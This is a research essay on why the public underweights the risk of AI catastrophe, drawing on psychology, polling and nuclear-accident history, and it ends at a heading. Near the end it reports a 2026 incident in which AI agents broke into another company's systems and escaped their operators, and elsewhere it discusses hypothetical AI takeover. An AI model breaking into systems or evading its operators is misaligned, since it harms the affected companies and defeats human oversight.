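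People were therefore more sceptical when the growth was exponential and fast, as the bias would predict. The date of 2055 was if anything too cautious, since by the study's own numbers 50% growth would cover all 125 million jobs by 2038. But a prediction about 2055 is also a much stronger claim than one about 4516, and someone who calculated the growth correctly could still doubt that any trend would continue at 50% a year for decades.

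The University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* (2024) says that two experiments in a later article by Meikle and Bryan Bonner confirm the bias for AI, but it gives no figures from them. An arithmetic error in the piece also illustrates how hard exponential growth is to grasp. It says that doubling a penny 64 times produces more than $184 billion, but the correct answer is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

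More recent forecasts also fit the bias only in part. In April and May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), members of the public expected the best AI model to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year, up from an hour and a half in April. Experts said 3.4 hours, so the two groups nearly agreed. For eight-hour tasks, the experts' median date was 2030 and the public's was 2037. (A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model passed three hours while the survey was still open.)

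Exponential growth bias is too small to account for the seven-year difference. The public's forecast for 2026 implies a gain of an hour and a half in about eight months. Someone who added the same gain every eight months would reach eight hours in early 2029, and someone who doubled the figure every eight months would reach it around the end of 2027. The public's median date is much later than either, so people must expect progress to slow sharply or have answered the two questions without connecting them.

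A convincing test would measure people's α with questions about money, then ask them to forecast AI progress and estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Researchers could then take a random half of them through the steps Lammers and colleagues used, and see whether their estimates of that chance rise along with their forecasts.

### Rejecting unwelcome conclusions

Meikle had more success with another explanation, motivated reasoning, which means judging a claim partly by whether one wants it to be true. He asked 802 people how the intelligence of humans and computers compares today and how fast computers are improving. He then calculated what their answers implied about 50 years from now and asked whether they agreed. For example, if someone said that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year, he told them their answers implied that computers would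 be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Other participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees.

Agreement averaged 4.29 out of 7 when humans were the ones overtaken and 4.54 when chimpanzees were. Among people who had chosen a growth rate of 50% or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. There is no obvious reason for the arithmetic to be less convincing when it concerns humans, so pride or fear probably played some part. Even so, the average for humans was above the midpoint of 4, so people leaned slightly towards accepting the conclusion.

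In another experiment, 639 people rated their agreement with predictions such as "machines will be able to do most human tasks by 2060." Agreement averaged 4.16 when the predictions stood alone and 4.15 when they mentioned a benefit, such as the freedom to pursue one's passions. It fell to 3.66 when they mentioned a harm, such as mass unemployment. Some of those who disagreed may have accepted that machines would become capable and doubted only the harm, much like people who believe in AI progress but not in catastrophe. This doubt need not be wishful thinking, since many economists would also expect new jobs to replace old ones.

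### Does a nearer danger worry people more?

An AI catastrophe may also feel too remote to take seriously. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed construal-level theory, which holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. For example, someone may think of next year's holiday as a rest by the sea, but the day before leaving they think about passports, sun cream and an early taxi. Psychological distance can depend on time, place, social closeness or probability, so an unlikely event can feel as remote as one in the next century.

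Many people seem to see an AI catastrophe as far away, as the Swedish survey suggested. The theory doesn't include the idea that abstract dangers matter less. Thinking abstractly may even remind people of general principles, such as a duty to future generations. Communicators added the prediction that people will worry more and demand more action if a danger seems closer.

Climate campaigners have tried to make the risk feel closer by talking about floods in the reader's own town instead of polar bears, but this has worked less well than one might hope. In the abstract of a 2025 article, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang connect their results to a larger literature on other risks, which finds that making people feel closer to a risk doesn't necessarily increase support for policies to reduce it. A local flood is easy to picture, but it is a much smaller harm than global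 warming as a whole, and someone who worries about it may prefer a higher river bank to a carbon tax.

Menon and Zhang's article reports the most direct test of the idea for AI. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three texts, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). The texts described expert predictions that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, and each gave a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that the survey took place in March 2024, when the earliest date was less than three years away. The texts mentioned occupations ranging from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses.

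Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies including limits on automation, funding for retraining and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work).

People who read about 2026 or 2030 were generally no more worried about losing jobs than those who read about 2060, and no more supportive of the policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, reading any of the texts modestly raised concern about unemployment but did not change policy views. Only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss by itself, although construal-level theory suggests that the most distant date should have the smallest effect.

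Menon and Zhang suggest that people found 2060 more credible. A nearer date makes a threat more alarming to those who believe it, but fewer people may find it credible, and the two effects could cancel out. The experiment didn't test this, because it didn't vary how credible the forecast was. The 2060 result could also be partly chance. With about 600 people per group, one text can reach statistical significance and another narrowly miss it even if their true effects are the same. The safest conclusion is that bringing the date forward by 30 years or more didn't increase worry as much as many campaigners would expect.

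The experiment tested job loss, not catastrophe. Many Americans were already worried about jobs, so the texts had less room to increase their worry. A 60-year-old worker can ignore a forecast of job loss in 2060 because she will have retired, but extinction that year would still kill her grandchildren. Dates might therefore matter more for extinction, or they might matter less because people reject the idea of extinction altogether. The same experiment could easily be rerun with extinction as the outcome to find out.

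### Imagining something that has never happened

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In a 2025 review of biases that could affect AI safety, Davies and Roy-Stang point out that nobody can remember an event that made humanity extinct, so the heuristic may lead people to underestimate such a danger. People can easily picture a deepfake because they have probably seen one, but they have no memory of an AI system escaping its operators and killing millions.

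Americans' responses to a 2025 YouGov question about possible causes of extinction partly fit this explanation. Nuclear war and a pandemic, which people know from history or their own lives, ranked well above AI. People also engage more with information they can relate to their own experience. Trippenbach and colleagues use this to explain the influence of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many had lived through the bombing of other cities.

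But more Americans also chose an asteroid than AI, though no one has ever seen an asteroid cause an extinction. Our long survival suggests that an asteroid is also very unlikely to end humanity this century. But people have a clear story of how it would happen, from the extinction of the dinosaurs. A vivid picture may therefore be enough to make a danger seem plausible, even if no one has seen it happen.

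Fiction often depicts AI catastrophe, and writers disagree about the effect. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that someone who has just watched killer robots destroy the world might see AI as more dangerous, while a film about friendly AI might have the opposite effect. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* help people imagine losing control of AI, but worry that heroes and killer robots make an AI takeover look like a superhero villain's plot instead of a matter for serious policy.

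Both effects are possible, even in the same person. A film shows the whole path from progress to catastrophe in two hours, so the viewer doesn't have to work out each step. She also learns from it what the danger looks like. Davies and Roy-Stang describe a related shortcut, the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge a case by how closely it resembles a typical example. If she pictures dangerous AI as a metal skeleton with a gun, a program that writes emails will seem harmless, whatever it can do.

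Survey evidence is mixed on whether films make catastrophic AI risk more or less believable. The Swedes who expected uncontrollable machines but not full automation of work may have had films in mind, which would mean that fiction makes the danger more believable. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme, as one would expect if films had made it look silly. But people could also dislike such messages because they avoid thinking about death or find the arguments weak.

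Films don't explain recent changes in opinion well. The share of people who named AI in Existential Risk Observatory surveys rose almost fivefold in under four years, while *The Terminator* had been familiar since 1984. Old films may have given people a ready-made picture, but something else must have made them take it more seriously, perhaps using AI or reading about real incidents. To measure the effect of fiction, researchers could randomly assign people to watch a clip of a robot uprising, a realistic drama about a loss of control, or a film about something else. They would need to ask separately how easily people can picture an AI catastrophe and how likely they think it is, because a clip could raise one and lower the other.

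### How strong the evidence is for each explanation

The table grades each explanation by whether researchers have shown it for AI, shown it only for other subjects, or merely suggested it.

| Explanation | Most relevant evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| People accept progress but doubt that AI will have goals or escape control | Field's survey of people with machine-learning experience | Shown for AI in that group, conjecture for the public |
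| Exponential growth bias | Levy and Tasoff on investments, Lammers and colleagues on Covid-19 | Shown only for other subjects |
| Motivated reasoning | Meikle's experiments on unemployment and on machines overtaking humans | Shown for AI, though the effects were small and none concerned extinction |
| Psychological distance | Menon and Zhang's experiment on job loss | Conjecture for catastrophe, and the closest test counts against it |
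| Availability | YouGov's ranking of extinction causes, which also has other explanations | Conjecture |
| Science fiction makes the danger more or less believable | Trippenbach and colleagues' and Davies and Roy-Stang's arguments | Conjecture in both directions |

Doubt that AI would have harmful goals or escape human control deserves the most weight as an explanation, because people could reason correctly and understand exponential growth perfectly and still have this doubt. However, nobody has measured it properly among the public. None of these explanations accounts for the voters who already think AI is likely to cause extinction but don't make AI a priority.

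## Why does a danger that people call likely weigh so little on them?

Believing that a danger is likely doesn't by itself make people afraid or ready to act. In 2026, a quarter of American voters told The Argument that AI was likely to cause human extinction but left it out of their top two issues. Psychologists have offered several possible reasons. People may judge a risk by how they feel about its source, fail to feel the difference between thousands of deaths and billions, avoid thinking about death, feel helpless, or expect the harm to fall on someone else. For AI, the best-documented of these is that people expect it to harm others more than themselves. But that explains indifference to job losses much better than indifference to extinction, which would kill everyone.

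### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues studied why some hazards feel riskier than others that kill more people. They asked people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine scales, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills many at once and how well science understands it. Researchers call this approach the psychometric paradigm.

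Ratings on several of the scales rose and fell together, so the researchers could reduce the scales to two factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Hazards high in dread seem uncontrollable, involuntary, deadly and able to kill many people at once. Hazards high in unfamiliarity seem new, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both factors, which helps explain why it frightens people more than cars do. Slovic also found that people wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded most.

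An AI catastrophe should score near the top on both factors, since it would kill huge numbers of people without their consent and has never happened before. The paradigm therefore predicts strong fear. It is better at explaining why 73% of Americans said in September 2026 that they were concerned about human survival than why so few make AI a priority.

AI itself is harder to place, because the word covers both a chatbot and a machine that nobody can stop. In April 2025, 41% of American adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they used AI tools at least sometimes. They chose to use these tools and know them well, so they have little reason to dread them. That may be why, in a spring 2026 YouGov poll, more than twice as many Americans said AI's advances made them "cautious" as said "scared". If people carry their feelings about chatbots over to an AI catastrophe, they will dread the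 catastrophe less than its description would suggest. Two studies that apply the psychometric approach to AI, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), don't settle whether people do this, because they focus on how people trade off risks against benefits.

The two factors may also be too simple. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on nine scales similar to the originals. Dread emerged clearly, but unfamiliarity did not form a separate factor, because newness and being unknown were tied to the dread factor at least as closely as to the second factor. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* goes further, arguing that novelty matters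 little, that researchers have measured dread badly, and that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained.

Yet Hussain and colleagues found that the nine scales explained 82% of the variation in perceived risk. The two claims may be compatible, because the 82% refers to average ratings of different hazards. Knowing that people on average dread nuclear war more than bicycles barely helps predict which of two neighbours worries more about AI, or which will vote on it.

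How much people dread a danger can also differ from how likely they think it is. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of nuclear war, which people dread intensely but consider fairly unlikely. The voters in The Argument's poll may instead call extinction likely without dreading it much.

### Judging AI by how it feels

The affect heuristic is the habit of judging how risky something is by how good or bad it feels. If people use it, they should see things they like as useful and safe, and things they dislike as useless and dangerous. In reality, though, risk and benefit often go together, because nobody would put up with a dangerous technology that had no use.

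Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues tested the idea in 2000. They gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power, then asked about both. People who read that the benefits were high tended to rate the risks lower, although the text hadn't mentioned risks. In another experiment, time pressure strengthened this inverse link between perceived risks and benefits, as expected if people were relying on feeling instead of analysis. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* describes the link as a consistent pattern for technologies from gene technology to carbon capture.

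The heuristic could explain how someone believes in an AI catastrophe without worrying about it. She may believe in it because of an argument she read, but feel calm because the AI she uses helps with her emails. This account fits an April 2023 Rethink Priorities poll of 2,444 American adults, in which 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, but 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in daily life. Worry correlated more strongly with expecting AI to do net harm than with expecting extinction, though Rethink Priorities cautions that the question about net harm may simply capture every kind of concern at once.

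More recent evidence fits the heuristic less well. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans using AI for research rose in Quinnipiac's polling, while the share saying AI does more harm than good rose in Gallup's. If using AI made people like it, and liking it made them think it safe, negative views should have become less common.

Users could have become calmer while everyone else became more hostile, and national averages wouldn't show it. But neither Rutgers nor YouGov found frequent users noticeably calmer than other people. Defenders of the heuristic could reply that people can use AI without liking it. Many use it because their employer expects them to, and someone who watches it do half of her job may come to like it less.

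A better test compares risk and benefit directly. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. On a five-point scale, 48.6% chose one of the two highest ratings for AI's risk to society, but only 24.1% did so for the risk to themselves. If one overall feeling determined both judgements, people who saw less risk to themselves than to society should also have seen more benefit to themselves. But almost the same share gave high ratings for the benefit to society (25.5%) as for the benefit to themselves (25.3%).

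Age doesn't fit the pattern neatly either. Americans aged 65 and over were the least likely of four age groups to rate AI as highly risky for society (44.1%), but also the least likely to rate it as highly beneficial (20.0%). Those aged 26 to 35 were the most likely to see high benefits and the second most likely to see high risks. Many Americans therefore seem to think AI could do a lot of good and a lot of harm, a combination people should find difficult to hold in mind if the heuristic is right. Individuals within each age group may still follow the heuristic, but these averages wouldn't show it.

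### Why billions of deaths may not feel worse than thousands

Slovic has argued that people become numb as the number of deaths grows. In a 1997 experiment he ran with David Fetherstonhaugh and others, people thought a programme that would save 4,500 refugees was more worthwhile when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. In 2007, Slovic, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein found that people gave about twice as much to help one hungry girl, described by name, as they gave after reading statistics about millions of hungry people.

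Numbness means that feeling grows more slowly than the number of deaths. Suppose it grows with the square root, so that 100 deaths feel ten times as bad as one. Then 6.4 billion deaths, 80% of humanity, would feel 80,000 times as bad as one, and all 8 billion would feel about 89,000 times as bad. The last 1.6 billion deaths would raise the death toll by 25% but the feeling by only 12%. The square root is an illustration, but any curve that flattens in this way has a similar effect.

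But the refugee experiment doesn't straightforwardly predict indifference to extinction. People seemed to care about the proportion of the camp the programme would save, and preventing extinction would save everyone. The result about the hungry girl is more relevant, because a warning about extinction has no individual victim to describe.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a direct test with AI, led by Tabi Ward. Her team recruited 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia through Prolific and measured their concern about AI before and after they read one short story. The stories covered biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem.

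Every story raised concern, and those about a single victim raised it slightly more. The researchers attributed the difference to how vivid people found the stories, not to how controllable the risk seemed. The most compelling story, and the only invented one, was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. So people can respond to an AI harm that hasn't happened yet if they can picture someone suffering from it.

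The difference between the versions was only about 0.06 points on the rating scale, so it can't explain much of the gap between belief and priority. The experiment also didn't vary the number of victims independently of how the story described them. To test numbness, researchers would have to keep the style constant and change only the death toll, from a thousand to a million to everyone.

### Do people see extinction as a special kind of loss?

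Extinction would kill everyone alive and also end humanity's future. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. His reason was that survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years.

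Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that most people do not consider extinction uniquely bad, as Derek Parfit had predicted. They asked British and American participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The study counted those who chose the latter as considering extinction uniquely bad. Other groups saw altered versions of the question.

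| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad, UK | Found extinction uniquely bad, US |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, and the text points out that only extinction rules out a long future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and the text says that survival would lead to a long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

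Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims' suffering and death unless something draws their attention to the future. The versions with zebras and infertility involved less immediate human suffering, and more people then saw extinction as a separate loss. For the infertility version, the increase was clear in Britain but narrowly missed statistical significance in America. The promise of a better future had the largest effect, so part of the disagreement with Parfit may be about how good the future will be rather than about ethics.

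Campaigners and the public may mean different things when they agree that extinction would be terrible. Schubert and colleagues found that people who work to reduce existential risks consistently saw extinction as uniquely bad. For them, a 1% chance of extinction may be much worse than a 1% chance of losing 80% of humanity, but most people would see the two as fairly similar.

This does little to explain the voters who call extinction likely, because a catastrophe that kills 80% of people would also justify making AI a priority. People also care about preventing extinction. In another American sample, 78% called it bad, and the average rating of how strongly it needs to be prevented was 6.0 on a seven-point scale. Respondents rated work to reduce the risk as somewhat more important than funding for areas such as education and health care (5.4, where 4 meant equally important). That survey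 asked about extinction in detail, which may have made it seem more urgent than it would during an election campaign.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) looked at the trade-off more closely in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants considered preventing extinction a priority for society and thought it deserved much more money. The median American participant saw a 5% chance of extinction this century from any cause, but people said the chance would have to be higher before preventing it became the top priority. Someone who believes the risk is 5% can therefore put prices or health care first without violating her own standard. To do the same, someone who calls extinction likely would have to require a very high probability before making it the top priority, or expect extinction to happen long after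 this century.

### Do people shut out reminders of death?

Campaigners often use terror management theory to explain why people reject warnings about extinction. Jeff Greenberg and other psychologists developed the theory in the 1980s. It holds that reminders of death cause anxiety, and that people protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their culture's values. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" triggers these defences, so people notice it and then dismiss it. They suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with it".

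That strong claim rests on an effect that other researchers have struggled to reproduce. In a classic 1994 experiment by Greenberg and colleagues, Americans asked to imagine their own death expressed more pro-American views than those asked to imagine watching television. Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in *Many Labs 4* with 2,220 participants in 21 laboratories, some of which followed a procedure that experts in the theory had advised on. They couldn't reproduce the finding with or without that advice. In their final analysis, thinking about death strengthened pro-American views by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, so the data are compatible with no effect.

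Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, who defend the theory, objected that the original plan called for at least 40 participants in each group. They found a significant effect when they included only the laboratories that met this target. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then ran the analysis under 45 combinations of rules for excluding participants and laboratories, and most of the results were evidence against the effect. This is more informative than failing to find an effect, because their method can distinguish evidence that an effect is absent from data too weak to show anything. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two further failed replications, with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States.

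One part of the theory has stronger support. In *Registered Replication Report Study 3 from Trafimow and Hughes 2012*, Rife and colleagues (2025) found that reminding people of death brings thoughts of death to mind, most strongly right after the reminder. The study had 3,447 participants in 11 countries. A warning about extinction may well have the same effect, but it remains doubtful that these thoughts then make people defend their existing views.

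Even if that step were real, becoming more patriotic is very different from rejecting a warning about AI. If such warnings made people ignore all bad news about AI, their concern about its present harms should also fall, but it didn't in an experiment at the University of Zurich. The theory also fits poorly with Quinnipiac's 73%, since few people seem to become defensive when an interviewer mentions human survival. A simpler explanation is that people may dislike thinking about their own deaths, which would make them less likely to raise the subject of extinction or click on an article about it.

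### Feeling helpless

People may also ignore a danger because they see nothing they can do about it. Psychologists use "efficacy" to mean the belief that an action would reduce a danger and that one can take part in that action. A fatalist believes neither, and may accept that AI will probably destroy humanity the way she accepts that the sun will eventually burn out.

Many Americans feel distant from the people who make decisions about AI. In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, only 5% thought that those leading its development represented their interests, while 37% thought they didn't and 54% said they didn't know enough to judge. But 69% thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, which suggests that most people think something can be done.

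Other evidence counts against widespread fatalism. The Americans Schubert and colleagues surveyed tended to feel morally obliged to prevent human extinction. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) presented 960 Americans with scenarios based on reported incidents and asked who should deal with the risks. Many named users and the public as well as governments and companies. But the scenarios involved failures such as a chatbot's false answers, which users can check themselves. People may feel much less able to stop a superintelligent machine.

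The most direct evidence that people passively accept AI's risks comes from an exploratory study by Meier and colleagues. They link this acceptance to emotional distance and to people coming to see the risks as normal, but describe their results as preliminary because the sample was small.

Helplessness can explain why AI ranks low among political issues only if people feel more helpless about AI than about other issues. One vote is no more likely to lower prices than to stop a rogue AI system. But voters have seen governments cut taxes and build hospitals, and they have heard candidates argue about both. They may have no idea what a government would do to keep a superintelligent system under control.

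### Expecting the harm to fall on others

In 1980, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked American students how likely various events were to happen to them, compared with their classmates. On average, they thought they were less likely than the others to suffer misfortunes such as a heart attack or divorce. Any one student could have been right, but they couldn't all have had a below-average risk. Psychologists call this bias comparative optimism.

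Americans' views on AI and jobs look similar. In April 2025, 56% told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 21% of those in work were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. The second figure had barely changed since May 2023, despite rapid progress in AI. (Anthropic's later survey, which found more than half of Americans afraid of losing their jobs, may have picked up a change in mood or just asked in a different way.)

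These answers needn't involve any bias. If AI eliminated one job in five, everyone could correctly predict fewer jobs while four-fifths of workers correctly expected to keep theirs. A concern rate of 21% would then be about right, as long as the concerned workers were the ones who would lose their jobs. To demonstrate a bias, researchers need to ask respondents to rate their own risk and the average person's on the same scale.

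In an October 2025 survey by Eom and colleagues, 34.7% of Americans gave AI one of the two highest risk ratings for "the average American", but only 24.1% did so for themselves. Because the sample was representative, the respondents were, taken together, the average Americans they were rating, so the two figures should have been similar. Some difference could be justified if AI were a severe danger to a few people and a slight one to everyone else, since most people would then face less risk than the average. But most people would have to know which group they were in.

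Overall, survey respondents expected about the same benefit for themselves as for the average American, but less harm. "Optimism" may be the wrong word for this, since optimists should also expect larger benefits for themselves than for others. The share who gave the two highest ratings for benefit was slightly higher for themselves (25.3%) than for the average American (22.7%), but so was the share who gave the two lowest (31.5% compared with 26.3%).

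People may overlook a tool's risks to themselves even when they are familiar with it. Li and colleagues describe earlier research by Oppenlaender and colleagues on programs that generate images from text. People generally knew that these programs could put others out of work but overlooked risks to individual users, such as legal trouble over copyright.

Comparative optimism in the ordinary sense can't apply to extinction, because nobody would survive it. People might still expect to survive a lesser catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. They can also think of extinction as something that will happen to other people, long after their own deaths. Pollsters could check how many voters in The Argument's poll think this way by asking them when they expect extinction to happen.

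### How to tell the explanations apart

Only two of these explanations have fairly direct evidence from research on AI. Ward's experiment showed that vivid victims increase concern, though only slightly, and Eom and colleagues showed that people see less risk to themselves than to the average American. For the affect heuristic, the AI evidence is correlational and mixed. The research on how bad extinction would be didn't involve AI, and fatalism rests on little more than one small preliminary study. Terror management has no direct AI evidence and a poor record elsewhere.

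The explanations make different predictions about what would lead people to give the danger more weight. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of the texts below or none, then ask how much they worry about an AI catastrophe and where they rank it among political issues.

| Text that people read | Explanation that predicts a stronger response |
|---|---|
| AI's benefits are smaller than most people think, with no mention of risk | Affect heuristic |
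| One named person dies in an AI catastrophe, with no death toll | Numbness to scale |
| Extinction would destroy a long and happy future | Neglect of the future |
| AI could permanently take control from humans without killing anyone | Avoidance of death |
| A specific law would greatly reduce the danger, and voters can help to pass it | Helplessness |
| A catastrophe would happen within the reader's lifetime and affect people like her | Expecting harm to fall on others |

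A text could affect people's worry and the priority they give the issue differently. Reading about an effective law might make people less worried, because it offers a way to avoid the danger, but more inclined to vote on the issue. A vivid story might do the reverse. The researchers would also need to check that the texts hadn't made extinction seem more likely, since that would change people's estimate of the risk rather than how much weight they give it.

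Most importantly, they would need enough people who already call extinction likely, because those are the people whose priorities need explaining. The Argument's poll of 3,008 voters included about 800 of them. Dividing that many between the six texts and a control group would put roughly 115 people in each group, far too few to detect an effect as small as the one Ward found.

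## Do alarming incidents change public opinion?

Alarming incidents can change public opinion within days, but the change often fades, and the AI incidents of 2026 had changed poll results only slightly by that autumn. Support for nuclear power fell after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, then recovered in several countries, sometimes within a year. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems. More Americans named AI as a possible cause of human extinction that August than in the previous December. But the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was no higher in September than in March.

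### How a focusing event is thought to work

A focusing event is a sudden, visible incident that draws public and political attention to a danger. The political scientist John Kingdon popularised the term in a 1984 book on how governments choose which problems to address. Thomas Birkland, who later studied earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills, added the condition that the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time, which makes it hard to conceal. Some AI incidents don't meet this condition, because a company can know for weeks what its systems have done before it tells anyone.

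Most people learn about an alarming incident from the news, which gives them an example of something they may have thought impossible. Slovic argued in the 1980s that an accident can have a "signal value" far greater than the harm it does, especially if the technology is unfamiliar, because people take it as a sign of worse to come. The partial meltdown at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island power station in March 1979 killed nobody at the time, but more than 100,000 people left the area.

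Changing one's mind in this way can be rational. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI companies have weak controls, and puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if the controls are weak and 1% if they are strong. Her overall estimate is 2.8%. She then reads about an escape that she considers four times as likely under weak controls as under strong ones. She should now put the chance of weak controls at 50% and the chance of a catastrophe at 5.5%. Her estimate of a catastrophe has almost doubled, but she would still tell a pollster that one was unlikely.

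How public opinion changes after the initial alarm is harder to predict. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which people are alarmed by a problem and eager to solve it, then discover what they would have to give up to do so, get bored or discouraged, and turn to a newer one. He thought some effect would remain, because the agencies and programmes set up during the alarm tend to outlast it.

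Before the July break-in, some observers already expected that only a shock would make AI a priority for voters. In a June 2026 discussion of the extinction poll by The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that the shock would have to be a crisis. Another participant, Lakshya Jain, compared AI to abortion. Polls hadn't shown how much overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. But that decision changed the law for millions of women at once, while an AI incident may not affect anyone a voter knows.

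### What nuclear accidents did to support for nuclear power

Nuclear power has the longest polling record before and after accidents. CBS News has asked Americans since the 1970s whether they approve of building more nuclear plants, and Ipsos MORI has asked Britons whether they support new plants to replace old ones. Gallup asks Americans a milder question, whether they favour nuclear energy as one source of electricity.

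| Accident | Poll | Before | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | CBS News, United States | 69% (1977) | 46% (1979) | |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | CBS News, United States | 46% (1979) | 34% (1986) | 57% (2008) |
| Fukushima, 2011 | CBS News, United States | 57% (2008) | 43% (March 2011) | |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Ipsos MORI, Britain | 47% (2010) | 36% (June 2011) | 50% (December 2011) |
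| Fukushima, 2011 | Gallup, United States | 57% (days before) | | 57% (March 2012) |

British support for nuclear power fell by 11 points after the Fukushima accident and recovered within the year. In the United States, Gallup found the same level of support just before the accident and a year later. Those two polls alone would not have shown the temporary change that CBS News found while the reactors were still in the headlines.

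The fall after Three Mile Island looks larger, but the two polls were nearly two years apart, and something else may have caused part of it. One possibility is *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, which opened twelve days before the accident. The polls before and after Chernobyl are seven years apart. Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap reviewed three decades of American polls in 1994 and found that opponents of new plants already outnumbered supporters before Chernobyl, so that accident added to an existing decline.

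After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, opinion of nuclear energy changed most in Japan, where the accident happened. That spring, the polling network WIN-Gallup International asked people in 47 countries what they thought of nuclear energy and what they had thought before the accident. Favourable views fell from 62% to 39% in Japan and from 34% to 26% in Germany. The earlier figures rely on memory, and people may misremember their old opinion as closer to their new one, so the true falls may have been larger.

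The Japanese took much longer than the British to change their minds back. It was 2023 before a poll by the Asahi newspaper found more people in favour of restarting reactors (51%) than against (42%). By then, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices. When Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, 59% of Germans told the broadcaster ARD that the closure was wrong. The government had settled on the closure date in 2011, a few months after Fukushima. A short-lived change in opinion can therefore have lasting effects if politicians act on it while it lasts.

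Energy prices can also move opinion without any accident. In Gallup's series, support for nuclear energy fell to its lowest point, 44%, in 2016, five years after Fukushima. Gallup suggested that cheap petrol had made energy seem less of a problem. Support was back at 61% by 2025.

### When a narrow escape makes people feel safer

All three nuclear accidents did obvious damage. Incidents that end without serious harm can have the opposite effect, as Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley showed in a series of experiments on near misses. In experiments published in 2008, they asked students, NASA staff and space-industry contractors to judge a fictional manager who had skipped safety checks before launching a spacecraft. Some read that the mission went smoothly. Others read that a design flaw caused a problem, but the sun happened to be in a position that saved the craft. A third group read that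 the craft was lost because of the sun's position.

The manager made the same decisions in every version, and only luck separated the narrow escape from the loss of the craft. People rated him about as highly after the narrow escape as after the smooth mission, and lower when the craft was lost. They seem to have treated the escape as a success. An organisation that thinks this way will promote the manager and keep skipping the checks.

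In later work on hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Those who saw it as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger next time and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that *almost* happened took more precautions. For example, someone whose house survives a storm may conclude that the house is sturdy or that they were lucky, and they are more likely to think they were lucky if a tree has crushed the neighbour's car.

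People can also read the July break-in both ways. Some may conclude that AI agents can already escape their operators, and others that the agents escaped and nobody died. If many more incidents end without serious harm, the second reading will become easier to believe, even if each incident comes closer to disaster than the last.

### The break-in and the disclosures that followed

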